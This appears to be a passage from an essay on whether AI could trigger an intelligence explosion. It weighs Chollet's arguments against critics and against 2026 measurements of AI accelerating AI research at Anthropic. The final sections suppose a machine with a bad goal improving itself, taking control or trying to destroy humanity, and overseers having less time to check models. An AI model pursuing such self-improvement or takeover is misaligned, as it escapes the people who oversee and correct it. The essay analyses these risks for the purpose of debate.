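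Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. On the usual chess rating scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, whatever the players' level. If a program gains 400 points a decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold every decade.

Thorstad invites his opponents to find a measure that shows consistent exponential growth. One candidate is the length of the software tasks that AI can do, measured by how long they take people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's models could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 and tasks of twelve hours two years later. The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four. This growth is much faster than linear, but the record covers only two years, and the figures measure skill at software, not efficiency at learning in general.

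### What the 2019 definition changes

Two years after the essay, Chollet gave up part of his argument from the No Free Lunch theorem. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he still uses the theorem to argue that no system is intelligent at everything. But he acknowledges that it assumes a uniform distribution over all possible problems, and that the problems of our universe are not distributed that way. That was Yudkowsky's main point. The paper keeps the essay's idea that intelligence depends on its situation and makes it more precise by requiring an evaluator to specify a scope of tasks.

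The paper also allows for machines that learn more efficiently than people. It suggests that researchers could treat building an intelligent system as an optimization problem by choosing a computable approximation of the formula and searching for systems that score well. A machine could run this search. If it found a better learner, which then took over the search, the result would be the loop that Chollet dismissed in 2017.

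These concessions weaken his claim that machines cannot design better machines, but not the argument about friction, since the paper doesn't address how long the search would take. Testing each candidate would mean training it on many tasks, and finding an improvement might take more testing as the candidates got better.

The paper gives no reason to think that a limit on scope is also a limit on speed. A chess program has a tiny scope and is extremely fast. Likewise, a machine that could do nothing but AI research might improve itself rapidly, and could then build other machines for other purposes. AI research has a much wider scope than chess, and may include judging which problems matter. But Chollet would have to show that no machine could cover that scope, and that doesn't follow from the fact that every scope has limits.

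One of Chollet's later arguments depends directly on his 2019 definition. In a post that Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Improving it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, and a ball that is already nearly round has little room for improvement. According to Towell, Chollet thinks people are already close to the limit. He also thinks people can get most of machines' advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, from tools like computers and databases.

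Learning efficiency must have some limit, because no learner can get more information out of its data than the data contain. If people are near that limit, intelligence as Chollet defines it can't grow a thousandfold beyond the human level. Thorstad suggests in a footnote that Chollet's measure could make claims about an intelligence explosion precise. Under that measure, the strongest of these claims might be false almost by definition.

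The danger would remain, though, because Chollet's formula does not include time. Suppose Anna and a machine both need ten experiments to discover how a new material behaves, but Anna takes a year and the machine takes a day. They learn equally efficiently from their data, so the formula gives them the same score. Yet the machine could make hundreds of such discoveries before Anna finished her first. A limit on efficiency does not limit how quickly a machine works, how many copies of it run at once, or how much skill those copies build up.

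Towell also doubts that people are near the limit, except at the kinds of problem their ancestors faced. People can keep only about seven things in mind at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but the person reading it can still think about only a few of them at a time. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, in which thousands of parts affect one another. His account of why people failed where AlphaFold succeeded is speculative, and Chollet could reply that people built AlphaFold, which makes it one of their tools. But Chollet's own view that intelligence depends on scope implies that people may be nearly optimal over one set of tasks and far from optimal over another.

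GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also suggest that people are some way from the limit, although the model may have started with more relevant knowledge.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

When Chollet wrote his essay, AI contributed very little to its own development. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent at the beginning of 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this overstates the gain in productivity, because more code is not necessarily better. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the newest model as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

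Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI. The average speed-up was about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent of it in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. But their method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

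Anthropic also tested how well its models choose the next step in a research session. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked each model what it would do instead. The best model of November 2025 chose better than the researcher 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. This suggests that the models' research judgment is improving. It does not show that their judgment is better than people's, because the test used only moments at which the researcher had chosen poorly, and another copy of Claude judged the answers.

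None of this measures how fast the models themselves improve. METR, the evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, tried to estimate that in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

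METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. The pace rose by 0.9 times its old level, so AI would account for a rise of about 0.7 times that level. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. He also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the findings may not apply to messier work.

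Outsiders can't check all of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic planned to go public at a $1.4 trillion valuation. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

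Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" refers to. In 2026, it was a company of people using AI, not a program rewriting itself. Chollet predicted something similar when he wrote that civilization would use AIs to keep improving AI.

His claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck now looks wrong. If AI sped up progress by doing work engineers used to do, a shortage of engineering work must have been holding progress back. His prediction of a roughly linear pace has also done badly so far, although a single doubling of the pace doesn't refute it. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, they might have moved to a steeper line. An explosion would require the pace to keep increasing, as each generation of models speeds up work on the next.

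Chollet's claim about friction was better supported. A 52-fold gain on a small, well-defined task, an eightfold gain in code and a reported fourfold gain in output accompanied only a twofold gain in the pace of improvement. The figures cover different periods and kinds of work, so they can't be compared directly, but some of the gains were probably lost to friction. In a May 2024 post quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet wrote that using language models to produce a hundred times more low-quality papers would slow science down. More code can cause a similar problem. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it, and lists research judgment, chips and energy as other possible limits.

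These limits may not have much effect for some time. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR had judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

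The evidence does not yet test Chollet's boldest prediction, that no AI will be able to develop one greater than itself. Anthropic says its systems cannot yet design their own successors, and people still decide which problems to work on. A machine-written summary of an interview with Chollet, published by Summify, suggests he may no longer believe this prediction. According to the summary, his company Ndea is pursuing recursive self-improvement and wants to remove people from the process. He reportedly thinks the core of an artificial general intelligence might need fewer than 10,000 lines of code, working with a large store of knowledge. He could want a self-improving system and still expect it to improve slowly, since he has always accepted that such systems exist. But if Ndea succeeded, it would be hard to argue that only a civilization can build a better mind.

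### Speed, goals and the time to correct them

None of these arguments depends on a system's final goals. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips and one whose goal was to cure diseases would need the same chips and face the same shortage of easy discoveries. Either would have an instrumental reason to improve itself, since a more capable successor with the same goal could do more to achieve it. A machine without any such goal could also do AI research because a company told it to. Whether the orthogonality thesis is true therefore doesn't settle whether an explosion is possible.

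How fast machines improve affects how dangerous a bad goal would be. Thorstad describes three difficulties for arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe without an intelligence explosion. If machines improve gradually, rival companies and governments have time to respond, so a single system is less likely to take control of everything. It is also harder to explain how a less powerful system could destroy humanity, since even a deliberate attempt using all existing nuclear weapons would probably fail. And if the danger is far in the future, it may be better to leave it to a later generation that knows more about the technology.

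The measurements from 2026 weaken the last of these points most. A twofold acceleration is far smaller than the explosion in Bostrom's model, and it leaves rivals close behind. But a company can then make two years of progress in one, and the people who check its models for bad goals can do only half as much checking between one level of ability and the next, unless AI speeds up their work as well.
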